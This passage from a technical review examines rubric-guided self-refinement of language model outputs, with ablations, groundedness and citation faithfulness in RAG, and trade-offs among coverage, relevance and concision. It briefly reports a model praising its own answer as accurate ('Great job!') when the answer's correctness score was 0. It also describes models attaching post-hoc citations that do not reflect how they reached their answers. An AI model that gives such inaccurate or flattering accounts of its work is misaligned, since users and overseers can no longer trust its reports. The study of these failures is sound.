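| Thematic overreach | no change | −5.7% | +3.0% | +7.4% |
| Scoring and explanation | +4.8% | +32.1% | −16.7% | −51.5% |

Without the coverage criterion, recall fell to about 0.34, below the 0.44 GPT-4.1 had scored in a single draft with no criteria. The only criterion left was the one against straying, and five rounds of revision toward it probably led the model to cut sentences it should have kept. The 32-point drop thus combines the loss of coverage's benefit with the harm the other criterion does when used alone.

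A full design for two criteria has four arms, and Dewri ran all of them except revision with no criteria. Final recall was 0.66 with both criteria, about 0.68 with coverage alone, and about 0.34 with thematic overreach alone. The missing arm would have been the baseline for measuring each criterion's effect. If it had scored 0.45, the same as the draft, coverage alone would have raised recall by about 23 points and thematic overreach alone would have lowered it by about 11.

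The e-SNLI removals covered three of the five criteria. Dewri dropped logical and lexical inferences together, so their effects can't be separated.

| e-SNLI: what was removed | Label accuracy | Match with human reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (actual score) | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Pragmatic inferences | +1.8% | −1.4% |
| Logical and lexical inferences | +1.8% | −7.0% |
| Scoring and explanation | +9.0% | −22.5% |

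Dewri takes the last row as evidence that the explanations keep the model from losing lines of reasoning between rounds. They may do so, but the measure also counts matches in the explanations, so removing them could lower the score even if the final answers were just as good.

The arm without explanations is more informative in the other tasks. Its recall was about 0.78 in SciFact, up from 0.74 in the first draft with criteria, and about 0.55 in PrivacyQA, up from 0.45. On these figures, revising with the criteria but no written assessment produced roughly a third of the gain in SciFact and half of it in PrivacyQA.

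Dewri didn't test any of the removals for significance. The confidence intervals for the gains from revision were about ±5 points for SciFact recall and ±8 points for PrivacyQA recall. If the removals are about as noisy, the coverage effects of 20 and 32 points are unlikely to be due to chance, but the effects of removing thematic overreach or pragmatic inferences could easily be.

### Criteria that rise and fall together

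GIER removed criteria from the prompt. Another approach is to edit the answers directly and check whether an answer can fail one criterion and still meet the others. If it can't, no experiment on prompts will separate the criteria's effects.

Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, changed one criterion's verdict at a time on 105 questions from HealthBench, a set of health questions with criteria written by experts. GPT-5.6-Terra answered each question, then made the smallest edit that would reverse the verdict on one criterion, without seeing the others. A judge marked the edited answer against the whole list. Edits that made an answer fail a criterion it had passed also made it fail at least one more in 53% of cases, while edits that made an answer pass a criterion it had failed also fixed another in only 29%.

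Damaging a text on one criterion therefore seems to affect other criteria more than repairing it does. This may be because deleting one passage can remove several things at once, while adding a missing fact usually satisfies only the criterion that required it. A judge who confuses the criteria could also produce part of this pattern. Either way, an ablation on such a list will show side effects caused by overlapping definitions, not by conflict between the criteria.

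In *Rubrics on Trial*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested whether a criterion is needed. They had a model write an answer that met every criterion, then edit it to break only the one being tested. A second model call checked that the edited answer still met the others. If a judge preferred the original, the criterion seemed to matter.

This test can mislead, as they show with a question about which of 21, 27 and 29 is prime. The proposed criterion requires the answer to check the options in at least two steps. Editing a good two-step answer to break this rule leaves only "Answer: (C)", which is worse because it gives no reason. But a model that had never followed the rule could have answered well in one step by noting that 29 is the only option not divisible by 3.

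Yang and colleagues therefore added a comparison between the best answer the model can write while breaking the criterion and a version of that answer edited to comply. They kept a criterion only if the complying answer won both comparisons. The resulting rubrics identified the better of two answers 79.2% of the time, averaged over nine test sets, compared with 76.1% with only the original comparison and 77.3% with only the added one. Removal experiments in general risk the flaw in their original test, because taking something out of an answer built around it can leave the answer incomplete and make the missing part look more valuable than it was.

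### Statistics for redundancy and predictive value

A record of which outputs passed which criteria can provide some information about the criteria without new experimental arms. Simple correlations aren't enough, because good answers tend to pass everything. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) therefore estimates each answer's overall quality and looks for dependence between verdicts that quality doesn't explain. Among the pairs of criteria with the most similar wording, the share that remained redundant after accounting for quality was only 3.4 to 11.9 percentage points above chance. Similar wording is therefore a fairly weak sign that two criteria overlap in practice.

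Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Critic Falls Behind*, use such records to choose criteria for improving AI agents. Their system, RuHarness, repeatedly revises the software around a model, including its prompts, tools and memory. A judge who doesn't know whether a run succeeded marks each criterion as satisfied, violated or not applicable. Two of the statistics they calculate are:

$$P(c) = \Pr(\text{run failed} \mid c \text{ violated}) - \Pr(\text{run failed} \mid c \text{ applied})$$

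$$\text{Red}(c) = \max_{c' \neq c} \frac{|V(c) \cap V(c')|}{|V(c) \cup V(c')|}$$

where $V(c)$ is the set of runs that violated $c$. The first is predictive value. To take invented numbers, suppose a criterion applied to 80 runs, of which 30 failed, and 26 runs violated it, of which 20 failed. Its predictive value is then 20/26 − 30/80, or about 0.39. Redundancy is 1 if another criterion flags exactly the same runs and 0 if no other criterion flags any of them.

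Of the eligible criteria, 29.9% had no positive diagnostic value, a combined score that includes $P(c)$. The estimate is deliberately cautious, so some of these may have had too little data. Still, guiding the revisions with the ten best criteria gave an average score of 53.7 on new tasks, compared with 49.0 for the whole list. Keeping the initial list throughout scored 44.4, compared with 45.8 for using no criteria. That gap is too small to rely on, but the fixed list clearly didn't help. Chen and colleagues found that the fixed list covered fewer of the current failures as the system improved, so an ablation result may also go out of date when the model or its prompt changes.

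Naming a criterion in the prompt may not help, even if the criterion predicts success well. Runs that violate it may fail because the agent was careless in general, and an instruction about one criterion may not fix that. A criterion with low predictive value may still belong on the list. *RubricCraft* (2026) points out that every attempt may satisfy a safety constraint or a rule to preserve existing content, so such a criterion can't distinguish good attempts from bad ones. If the rule is also in the prompt, the agents may be obeying it only because it is there, and a researcher would have to remove it to find out.

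## Groundedness: asking a model to stay with its source

An output is grounded to the degree that the source in the prompt supports its statements. People want this when they need a model to answer from a contract or a research paper alone. Developers want it in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a program searches for relevant passages and puts them in the prompt with the question.

Many researchers call this property faithfulness. Xiong, He and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders*, count an answer as unfaithful if it contradicts the retrieved passages, adds details they don't contain, or goes further than they justify. Others use the word differently, to mean that an explanation or citation reflects how the model actually reached its answer.

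### Support, truth and citation

Suppose a model has two passages about the museum from the earlier example. Passage [1] is the notice with the opening hours, and passage [2] is the café menu. Each of these answers has a citation in the correct format:

| Answer | Is it true? | Do the passages support it? | Does the cited passage support it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Admission is free [1]." Neither passage mentions prices, but admission is in fact free. | yes | no | no |
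| "It stays open until 9 on the first Friday [1]." The museum ended late opening last month and left the old notice up. | no | yes | yes |
| "It is closed on Mondays [2]." | yes | yes | no |

A groundedness criterion rules out the first answer and allows the second. The model could not tell from the notice that the notice is out of date. Correcting the third answer only requires changing the number in the brackets.

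An accurate quotation may not support the claim attached to it. One SciFact claim was that decreased diastolic blood pressure is associated with abdominal aortic aneurysm. Without criteria, GPT-4.1 correctly quoted the abstract's finding that *raised* diastolic pressure had the greater effect on aneurysm, but then argued from a second statistic that the abstract supported the claim. With the criteria, its first critique noted that this interpretation wasn't in the text, and its final answer, "refute", was correct. Such corrections were rare. Dewri found that revision changed only two of the 100 SciFact verdicts, one of them for the worse.

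A citation can also be correct without showing where the answer came from. A model may answer from its training and then attach whichever passage fits. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this post-rationalization in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, and found that up to 57% of citations lacked faithfulness in this sense.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested for post-rationalization by altering the passages a model could cite. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answered questions from five passages, with one citation per sentence. A program then copied four words from a sentence in the answer into a passage that the sentence hadn't cited, and the model answered again. In one case, the model had named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited an article about Ledger. After the program added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the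 plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon.

The citation moved in this way for 9% to 15% of sentences on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a set based on web pages. All of these answers had followed the instruction about citation format, because Khan and Bhuyan had discarded those that didn't. The test shows that a few matching words can attract a citation, but not that the original citation to the Ledger article was unfaithful.

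*Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?* (2026) makes a similar distinction for written reasoning, separating answers that the retrieved context supports from rationales that reflect the model's own decision process. A reader with the source can check whether it supports an answer but not whether a rationale reflects that process, so a revision prompt that asks for groundedness can reasonably aim only at support.

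### What the measures miss

The simplest measures count words that the output shares with the source. Examples are GIER's grounding ratio and ROUGE, a family of scores for overlapping words and word sequences. These measures penalize accurate paraphrases and can reward misleading selections. Every word of "Late opening until 9 on Friday" comes from the museum notice, but the notice doesn't support it, because the model has left out "first".

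An entailment model, which estimates whether a statement follows from a passage, comes closer to the definition. It can accept a paraphrase but has trouble with short answers. "Only the first one" is a good reply to a question about Friday evenings, but by itself it isn't a statement that the notice could support.

Automatic detectors also make many mistakes. Xiong and colleagues compared 21 detectors of several kinds on answers by Llama 2 7B. Their balanced accuracy ranged from 0.50, the score for guessing, to 0.76. A simple prompt asking a model to judge scored 0.67. These are old, small models, and a current model would probably judge better.

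Citation recall and precision use entailment to check each citation. Recall is high when the cited passages support the statements that cite them, and precision falls when an answer has unnecessary citations. These measures would detect the reference to the café menu. However, recall also falls when a supported statement has no citation, and neither measure can detect post-rationalization when the cited passage supports the claim.

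The result also depends on what the judge reads. *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026) first reported that the sources supported 40.2% of the wiki's cited claims and 18.9% of the RAG system's. But the judge had received shortened passages for 128 of the 132 RAG claims and complete ones for all the wiki's claims. When the same judge read the full passages, 57 of the 132 verdicts changed and the RAG system scored higher than the wiki.

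### The same criteria in four models

GIER gave four models the same SciFact criteria, and the grounding ratio rose in one and fell in the other three:

| Model | Grounding ratio, draft with criteria | Grounding ratio after five rounds | Change in recall of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.58 | 0.63 | +0.11 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.48 | 0.36 | +0.07 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.43 | 0.41 | +0.05 |
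| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.49 | 0.38 | +0.07 |

The 95% confidence interval for GPT-4.1's gain is 0.03 to 0.07. Dewri didn't test the other models' results statistically. If they are about as noisy, the drops of 0.12 and 0.11 are real, while Gemini's change of 0.02 could be due to chance.

Dewri suggests that Gemini and Llama tended to paraphrase instead of quoting, perhaps because of weaker instruction tuning or a preference for coherent text. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain GPT-4o mini, which had the largest drop. It also doesn't fit well with the last column. Recall counts only quoted evidence, so all three models were quoting from more of the evidence as their ratios fell.

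They may have written more around the quotations, which lowers the ratio just as paraphrasing does. Dewri doesn't report the lengths that could distinguish these explanations, and the rationale could be just as well supported in either case. The coverage and conciseness criteria also affected GPT-4.1's ratio, so a model that followed the coverage criterion more readily than the conciseness criterion would show the same pattern.

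The criteria treat paraphrase inconsistently. "Textual grounding" requires quotes, while "source faithfulness" only rules out content from outside the source, so a careful paraphrase can fail the first and pass the second. GPT-4.1 evidently took the first literally, because one of its critiques recommended replacing "minor paraphrasing" with direct quotes. The table is therefore better evidence about how models respond to a request for quotations than about whether they stay within the source. Someone who wants claims supported by the source, but doesn't need them quoted, would do better to state that in the criterion.

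### Adding an outside metric: ProMiSe and A2R

Two systems from 2024 combined stated criteria with automatic scores. In *Self-Refinement of Language Models from External Proxy Metrics Feedback*, Ramji, Lee and colleagues (2024) introduced ProMiSe, which answers questions about a document and revises for one principle at a time. The principles are specificity, faithfulness to the document, and relevance to the conversation. It works as follows:

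1. The model writes several answers from a prompt that mentions the desired principles, and the program keeps the one that scores best on the most metrics.
2. If that answer passes a threshold on every metric, the program returns it.
3. Otherwise the model writes one revision for each principle, guided by three examples of a worse answer and a better one.
4. The program picks the best revision and keeps it only if it passes every threshold or improves enough on the previous answer. It repeats steps 3 and 4 up to a set limit.

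The metrics were three ROUGE scores and WeCheck, which uses entailment to check factual consistency. The table gives results on all four for two test sets and two models. K-Precision measures overlap with the document, and ROUGE-L measures overlap with the human answer.

| Test set and model | Overlap with document | Overlap with human answer | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiDoc2Dial, Flan-T5-XXL | 81.6 → 83.1 | 22.3 → 22.4 | 33.0 → 36.1 |
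| MultiDoc2Dial, Llama 2 13B | 76.8 → 77.4 | 20.4 → 20.1 | 38.6 → 42.6 |
| QuAC, Flan-T5-XXL | 91.4 → 91.9 | 38.2 → 35.9 | 17.8 → 21.5 |
| QuAC, Llama 2 13B | 88.0 → 88.1 | 28.9 → 26.8 | 28.7 → 32.6 |

The gains in overlap with the document are small partly because most answers didn't change. In a sample of 2,551 MultiDoc2Dial questions, Flan-T5's first and final answers differed for 504, so the average rise of 1.6 points is roughly 8 points per changed answer. But ProMiSe selects revisions partly by their overlap with the document, which by itself would raise a similar measure somewhat. The answers also became longer, and three of the four moved further from the human answer.

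Ramji and colleagues also used a separate development set to count how often the metrics agreed. All three ROUGE scores rose in 305 of Flan-T5's revised answers, indicating that they were closer to the source, but WeCheck rated 195 of those less consistent with it. The study had no human judges. GPT-4, acting as the judge, generally preferred the revised answers on MultiDoc2Dial. The exception in the study was QuAC with WeCheck as the only metric, which Ramji and colleagues attribute to WeCheck's difficulty with short answers.

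The second system, A2R, gives the scores to the model. Lee, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, Assess, and Refine*, had GPT-3.5 answer questions from search results, and the first prompt already told it to use only those results and to cite at least one in every sentence. A program then scored the answer for correctness, citation recall and citation precision. The model turned the scores into written feedback and revised. A comparison arm revised without the scores. These are the citation results for about 100 questions from each dataset:

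| Dataset | Measure | First draft | Two revisions without scores | Two revisions with scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | Recall | 43.2 | 34.5 | 52.0 |
| ASQA | Precision | 61.1 | 48.9 | 65.2 |
| ELI5 | Recall | 9.4 | 8.0 | 11.7 |
| ELI5 | Precision | 29.5 | 22.7 | 32.3 |
| QAMPARI | Recall | 17.7 | 9.2 | 20.1 |
| QAMPARI | Precision | 19.0 | 20.3 | 22.2 |

Revision without scores lowered citation recall on all three datasets, and revision with them raised it. The comparison favors A2R, though, because the same metrics were used to guide the revision and evaluate the result, and the correctness score came from reference answers that a deployed system wouldn't have. The scores also determined when revision stopped, which could protect a good answer from further changes.

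The feedback was fairly general. When citation recall was low, the prompt instructed the model to recommend credible sources for each factual statement, which mostly restates the original rule. In one case the model wrote that the answer was "factually accurate" and added "Great job!" even though the correctness score was 0. So the useful part of the feedback may have been the information that this answer had failed a specific standard, which a criterion alone doesn't provide. ProMiSe's metrics contributed even more, since they could be used to reject a bad revision after the model had written it.

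Neither system reliably showed the model which words lacked support. Xiong and colleagues designed their detector, RAGLens, to do this. It reads features inside the language model that tend to be active when an answer departs from its source, and can either flag the whole answer to the model or mark the suspect words. *FVA-RAG* (2025) searches for evidence against the draft. If the new passages contradict the draft strongly enough, the revision prompt instructs the model to base the correction on them and to answer conservatively when the evidence is limited.

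### When the source is noisy

A model that sticks closely to retrieved passages can make a good answer worse, because the passages are often about the wrong thing. Kashani Motlagh, Gwinnup and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Return or Revise?* on 25,870 factual questions. Llama 3.1 8B first gave a short answer from memory, then revised it after receiving five Wikipedia passages. The prompt told it to keep its answer unless the passages clearly supported a different one.

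Accuracy rose from 47.4% to between 53.7% and 57.8%, depending on the search method. Revision corrected 18% to 26% of wrong answers (the repair rate) and made 6% to 7% of right answers wrong (the damage rate). Better search increased repairs but did little to reduce damage. Reranking the results of a keyword search raised the repair rate from 20% to 26%, while the damage rate went from 7.0% to about 6.5%.

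Much of the damage came from the passages. Revision made 17% to 21% of the correct drafts wrong when no passage contained an accepted answer, compared with 2% to 3% when at least three did. In about four-fifths or more of the cases where revision introduced an error, the new wrong answer appeared somewhere in the passages, so a simple overlap measure would have scored it as grounded. For example, when asked who wrote the screenplay of *The Terminal*, the model correctly answered Sacha Gervasi, but after reading passages about *The Terminator*, it changed the answer to William Wisher Jr.

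Sometimes the model misread a passage that contained the right answer. In one case, it had correctly named Anne Boleyn as Henry VIII's second wife, and the top passage confirmed this, but it switched to Anne of Cleves, whom the same passage mentions as a later wife.

Kashani Motlagh and colleagues also tested a second wording of the revision rule. The original, cautious rule told the model to keep its answer if the evidence was insufficient, irrelevant, ambiguous or conflicting. The neutral rule told it to choose whichever answer the evidence supported better. The rest of the prompt stayed the same. The published accuracies imply these rates:

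| Search method | Repair rate, cautious | Repair rate, neutral | Damage rate, cautious | Damage rate, neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching by meaning | 17.7% | 18.7% | 6.4% | 9.5% |
| Keywords | 20.1% | 20.9% | 7.0% | 9.1% |
| Keywords, then reranking | 25.5% | 26.3% | 6.5% | 7.9% |

The neutral rule repaired slightly more answers but damaged considerably more, so overall accuracy was 0.3 to 0.9 points lower. This was one test on one small model, and it measured correctness rather than groundedness. Still, it cleanly compared two ways to ask for an answer that the evidence supports, and it suggests that a grounding criterion should tell the model what to do when the source doesn't settle the question.

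Revising a draft may not be the best way to use the passages. The researchers also had models answer from the passages without seeing the draft. Llama did worse this way than by revising, while OLMo 3 7B did slightly better. For both models, a trained selector that chose between the draft and the fresh answer beat one that chose between the draft and its revision, by about two points for Llama and four for OLMo. Llama's fresh answers, though less accurate overall than its revisions, were right on more of the questions the draft got wrong.

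## Relevance, coverage and concision: criteria that pull against each other

A statement can be fully supported by its source and still not belong in the answer. Relevance, coverage and concision are criteria for what belongs. An answer is relevant to the degree that its content bears on the question. Its coverage is the share of the needed content it contains. It is concise if it uses no more words than its content needs.

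An answer can be any two of relevant, complete and concise without being the third. Suppose the visitor from the earlier example asks for the museum's Friday hours, which are 10 to 5, except on the first Friday of the month, when the museum stays open until 9.

| Answer | Relevant? | Covers the question? | Concise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "10 to 5." | yes | no | yes |
| "10 to 5, or 10 to 9 on the first Friday of the month. It is closed on Mondays." | no | yes | yes |
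| "On most Fridays the museum opens at 10 in the morning and closes at 5 in the afternoon. On the first Friday of the month it also opens at 10 in the morning, but it closes at 9 in the evening." | yes | yes | no |

The answer that mentions Mondays would have all three properties without its last sentence, so they are compatible. They conflict when a model can't tell which content the question needs. Adding a sentence that may not be needed could improve coverage or harm relevance, and cutting it could remove something the question needs.

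### More right sentences and more wrong ones

GIER's privacy-policy task shows this conflict clearly because the model only selects sentences, so recall measures coverage and precision (the share of selected sentences that are correct) measures relevance. Dewri's coverage criterion required context, nuances, conditions and exceptions as well as information, while the criterion against thematic overreach excluded privacy themes that "significantly widen the scope" of the response.

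Along with the 21-point gain in recall, five rounds of revision lowered GPT-4.1's precision from 0.68 to 0.53. The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 6 to 23 points, and nearly all of it came in the first three rounds. The other models lost precision too:

| Model | Precision, before and after revision | Thematic drift, before and after revision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.68 → 0.53 | 0.69 → 1.36 |
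| GPT-4o mini | 0.76 → 0.57 | 0.41 → 1.45 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.69 → 0.52 | 0.69 → 1.21 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 → 0.51 | 0.78 → 1.21 |

GPT-4.1 arguably made a fair trade. The other three lost 10 to 19 points of precision for only three to eight points of recall.

To calculate thematic drift, the average distance of the wrong sentences from the question's theme, Dewri arranged the themes of privacy policies, such as data security and data retention, along a line and numbered them so that related themes are close together. A classifier then assigned a theme to each sentence. If the question's theme is number $X$ and the $m$ wrong sentences have themes $Z_1, \dots, Z_m$, then

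$$\text{drift} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} |Z_j - X|$$

Suppose the question has theme 3 and the wrong sentences have themes 3, 4 and 6. The distances are 0, 1 and 3, so the drift, which is their average, is 1.33, close to GPT-4.1's final score. Dewri takes scores near 1 to mean that the wrong sentences mostly come from neighboring themes. An average can't establish that, since in this example one of the three sentences is far away. The scores also depend on how Dewri ordered the themes.

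For questions about accessing, editing or deleting personal data, GPT-4.1's final selections contained 90 sentences. Only seven were about that theme, while 42 were about the company's own collection and use of data. Dewri points out that policies contain little about access, editing and deletion and a lot about collection and use, so some of these sentences may have been the best available. Others were plainly unnecessary, such as a promise not to record PIN codes, which the model selected for the question "Can companies buy my info?" along with sentences about advertising partners and disclosure to third parties.

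### Answers to unanswerable questions

According to the dataset, half of the 100 questions had no answer in the policy. GPT-4.1 answered 21 of these 50 in its first draft with criteria, and 33 from the first round of revision onward. It also recognized more of the answerable questions, 46 instead of 41, but that didn't make up for the extra false answers.

Dewri read all 33 and judged 11 to be clearly poor or irrelevant. Another nine included sentences that were at least on topic, and the remaining 13 answered a broader or different question. For example, the model treated "Is anything not mentioned installed on my phone?" as a question about data collection, though no policy could answer it. When a user asked whether a company keeps personal data after the app is removed, the selection included a sentence on how to uninstall the app.

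Some of the dataset's labels are also doubtful. One question labeled unanswerable was whether the user's information is safe from hackers, but the model found sentences about encryption and intrusion monitoring. So not all 33 answers are real mistakes, but the increase is still a problem for anyone who needs to know when a policy doesn't address their question.

### Why the theme criterion didn't prevent this

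The criterion against thematic overreach was probably too weak. It applied only to sentences from other themes, and only if they widened the scope significantly, so a sentence that was on theme but added nothing to the answer was still acceptable. But the coverage criterion required "relevant context", and a long policy nearly always has more of that to add.

Neither criterion included an instruction to leave a question unanswered when the policy didn't address it. The coverage criterion may have made the model more likely to answer, because an empty selection can look incomplete even though it contains nothing off-theme.

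The revision prompt also called the criteria "equally important" and told the model not to prioritize one over another, but their effects were unequal. In the removal tests, the overreach criterion had a strong effect alone but made little difference alongside the coverage criterion.

### Side effects outside the rubric

Dewri measured the properties listed in the criteria. In *RubRIX*, Goel, Lee and colleagues (2026) also checked some properties that weren't in their criteria. They collected more than 20,000 online posts by caregivers, about half of them from a dementia forum, and had six models reply. GPT-5-nano marked each reply against 29 yes-or-no questions about risk, such as whether it missed signs of distress or gave wrong medical information. Each model then revised its reply using these marks, the evidence for them and a list of recommendations, so this was guided refinement.

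The risk score is the share of the 29 questions that found a problem. One revision changed it as follows:

| Model | Dementia forum | General caregiving forum |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | −97% | −98% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −97% | −96% |
| Phi-3 Mini | −81% | −97% |
| MedAlpaca 7B | −54% | −49% |
| Qwen3 4B | −51% | −36% |
| Medichat Llama3 8B | −51% | −25% |

The headline range of 45% to 98% omits the two smallest reductions. The first replies had only about one to four of 29 possible problems. GPT-5-nano both wrote the feedback and scored the result, which favors the revised replies. Clinicians who compared 50 pairs of replies described the gains in empathy as modest but consistent. They also found some new errors, including a reference to a "sunshine list" that may not exist.

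The side effects, averaged over all models and both forums, were small:

| Property | First reply | After one revision | After two revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words per reply | 306 | 334 | 314 |
| Words per sentence | 20.5 | 20.9 | 20.1 |
| Reading level (Coleman–Liau index) | 11.7 | 10.8 | 8.5 |
| Letters per word | 4.37 | 4.20 | 4.08 |
| Share of repeated words | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.46 |

The replies became easier to read, as measured by the Coleman–Liau index, which estimates the US school grade a reader needs. They were 9% longer after the first revision, but most of the extra length was gone after the second.

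However, none of these measures captures relevance or coverage. In one case, Claude's first reply told a family to contact care facilities immediately and consult a lawyer about power of attorney. The revised reply, which Goel and colleagues print in shortened form, said that the situation "may benefit from professional guidance". It is less presumptuous, but if it left out the practical steps it is also less useful, and word counts wouldn't show that.

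### Three criteria, together or in turn

Research on summaries has tested more directly what happens when a model revises for several properties. Yun, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *ReFeed*, used three measures:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\text{sentences without factual errors}}{\text{all sentences}} \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{\text{key facts included}}{\text{all key facts}}$$

$$\text{conciseness} = \frac{\text{sentences that contain a key fact}}{\text{all sentences}}$$

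Completeness means the same thing as coverage, but conciseness in this sense is closer to relevance. The long-winded answer about Friday hours would score 100% for conciseness because both of its sentences contain a needed fact, while the answer that mentions Mondays would score 50%.

Llama 3.1 8B revised the summaries with the help of an automatic evaluator, which flagged faulty sentences and missing facts. GPT-4o then judged the results:

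| Revised for | Faithfulness | Completeness | Conciseness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original summaries) | 78.0 | 46.4 | 76.4 | 66.9 |
| Faithfulness only | 80.7 | 45.9 | 80.4 | 69.0 |
| Completeness only | 80.4 | 62.0 | 79.0 | 73.8 |
| Conciseness only | 76.7 | 44.2 | 86.3 | 69.1 |
| All three in turn, new prompt each time | 78.4 | 51.5 | 84.8 | 71.6 |
| All three in turn, one conversation | 78.9 | 53.2 | 80.0 | 70.7 |
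| All three together | 80.1 | 56.0 | 83.6 | 73.2 |
| All three together, after special training (ReFeed) | 82.7 | 60.0 | 83.4 | 75.3 |

Yun and colleagues conclude that focusing on one property compromises the others, but their results only partly support this. Revising for conciseness alone lowered completeness by 2.2 points, and two earlier methods designed only for faithfulness lowered it by 2.6 and 3.6 points. However, revising for completeness alone improved all three properties, and its average was slightly higher than that of untrained joint revision.

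Revising for all three properties didn't push any of them below its starting level, whether the model handled them together or in turn, but the gains were smaller. Completeness rose by 15.6 points when it was the only target, by 9.6 when the model handled all three together, and by 5.1 when it took them in turn with a new prompt each time. Human judges, who scored summaries of 15% of the documents, also gave joint revision a higher average (72.5) than either version of revising in turn (about 69).

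That comparison put the sequential methods at a disadvantage because they always ended with conciseness. Yun and colleagues tried other orders in a separate test with better feedback. When each criterion had its own prompt, completeness scored 63.2 if it came last but only 55.3 if conciseness did, probably because the model then cut facts it had added earlier. With completeness last, the three scores averaged 76.1, about the same as for joint revision (75.5 to 76.7, depending on the order of the feedback). The main advantage of joint revision is therefore that it doesn't depend on finding a good order. It also takes one call instead of three.

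ReFeed improved on this by training the small model on 7,700 examples in which a larger model, QwQ 32B, reasoned about the feedback. In these examples, QwQ resolved conflicts between the criteria and rejected mistaken feedback. QwQ, given only a prompt, did slightly better than the trained model, so the reasoning models now in common use may not need this training.

*Learning to Control Summaries with Score Ranking* (2026) offers a possible reason why completeness could rise without any loss of conciseness. It measured the trade-off between the two across 13,348 pairs of documents and summaries. Among the best summaries, meaning those that no other summary beat on both properties, an extra point of completeness went with a loss of 1.0 to 1.8 points of conciseness, depending on the evaluator. Some loss is inevitable in such a group, since a summary that gained on one property without losing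 on the other would beat its neighbor. But these summaries already scored at least 80% on both, while the ones that Yun and colleagues revised started at 46% for completeness, so they had plenty of room to become more complete before they had to become less concise.

### Ranking the criteria

Dewri proposes weighting or ranking the criteria as future work. Changing their order in the prompt is a poor substitute for a ranking, at least when the model handles all the criteria together. In the *ReFeed* tests of that approach, reordering the feedback changed each score by less than two points.

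Weights such as "Coverage 70%, relevance 30%" also don't determine whether a particular sentence should stay. A rule for doubtful cases can settle that, for example "Add a sentence only if the answer would be incomplete without it." The experiment with Wikipedia passages described earlier supports this approach, because telling the model to keep its answer when the evidence was unclear prevented more errors than it left uncorrected.

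A program can also exclude some decisions from the revision. If Dewri's program had kept GPT-4.1's first decision about whether each policy answered the question, and let the model revise only the selected sentences, accuracy on that decision wouldn't have fallen.

### One revision per criterion

Another remedy is to revise for one criterion at a time, and only when the output falls short on it. *LongSumEval* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on summaries. A language model wrote questions about the document, and coverage was the share that could be answered from the summary. To measure consistency, it also wrote questions about the summary and compared the answers found there with those found in the document. If coverage was below a threshold, the model received the unanswered questions and revised the summary. The program turned to consistency only once coverage was high enough.

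Coverage rose on all five datasets, by 9% to 40% of its original value, and consistency rose on four. On the fifth, a set of scientific papers, coverage rose from 0.53 to 0.59 while consistency fell from 0.78 to 0.73. The order of the checks may have contributed to the drop in consistency. If a summary never reached the coverage threshold, the program used up its rounds on additions and never checked them for errors.

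When summaries of these papers began with low consistency, both properties improved, with consistency rising from 0.54 to 0.69. This could mean revision does less harm when there is a real fault to fix. But summaries selected for a low score tend to score higher the second time by chance, so the true gain is probably smaller.

### Keeping the earlier draft

The *LongSumEval* program returned its last version even if an earlier one was better. GIER's prompt asked the model to bring back anything an earlier version had handled better, but precision still fell. A program can preserve earlier improvements more strictly by scoring every draft and choosing among them.

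Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-ReSum*, used such a rule. Language models scored each summary from 1 to 5 for clarity, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, and any score below 4 led to a revision, up to three times. If no draft reached 4 on everything, the program returned the one whose lowest score was highest:

$$t^* = \arg\max_t \, \min_i \, q_i^{(t)}$$

where $q_i^{(t)}$ is draft $t$'s score on property $i$. As printed, the procedure never scores the third revision, so it can't return it.

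Human judges preferred the refined summaries in 89% of cases. This figure is for the whole procedure, so it doesn't show how much the selection rule contributed.

The rule of comparing versions by their lowest score protects the weakest property but not the others. Suppose a draft scores 5 for accuracy and 2 for coverage, and its revision scores 3 for accuracy and 5 for coverage. The program would choose the revision because its lowest score is 3 instead of 2, even though accuracy has dropped by two points. For a medical or legal summary, it would be safer to set a minimum accuracy score and reject any revision below it, however much coverage improves.

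A stricter program could reject every revision that lowers any score. In the privacy-policy task, this rule would probably have blocked many of the revisions that raised recall. The program would also need a usable score for relevance. Dewri calculated precision from an answer key, which a deployed system wouldn't have. GPT-4.1 scored its own selections for thematic overreach in every round, but this didn't prevent the drift.

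## Confidence: three meanings and their different effects

Without an answer key, a program can still ask the model how sure it is of an answer. Refinement prompts therefore often mention confidence, though the word has several meanings. Suppose a model tells the museum visitor, "I think it may be open late on some Fridays," and a developer wants the revision to take confidence into account. The developer could mean any of these:

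- The wording should express as much certainty as the answer deserves. The notice gives the hours plainly, so the hedging is unwarranted.
- The model should keep its answer if it is sure of it.
- The program should ask the model to rate its confidence, and request a revision only if the rating is low.

Correcting the wording can leave the answer itself unchanged. An instruction to keep answers the model is sure of affects which answers are kept, and a confidence rating determines whether the model revises. A prompt that just asks for a "confident" answer may do none of these things, because the model can comply by deleting "I think" and "may".

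### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. About 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. Here is an invented example with ten answers:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 4 | 80% | 10 points |
| 60% | 5 | 2 | 40% | 20 points |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each group:

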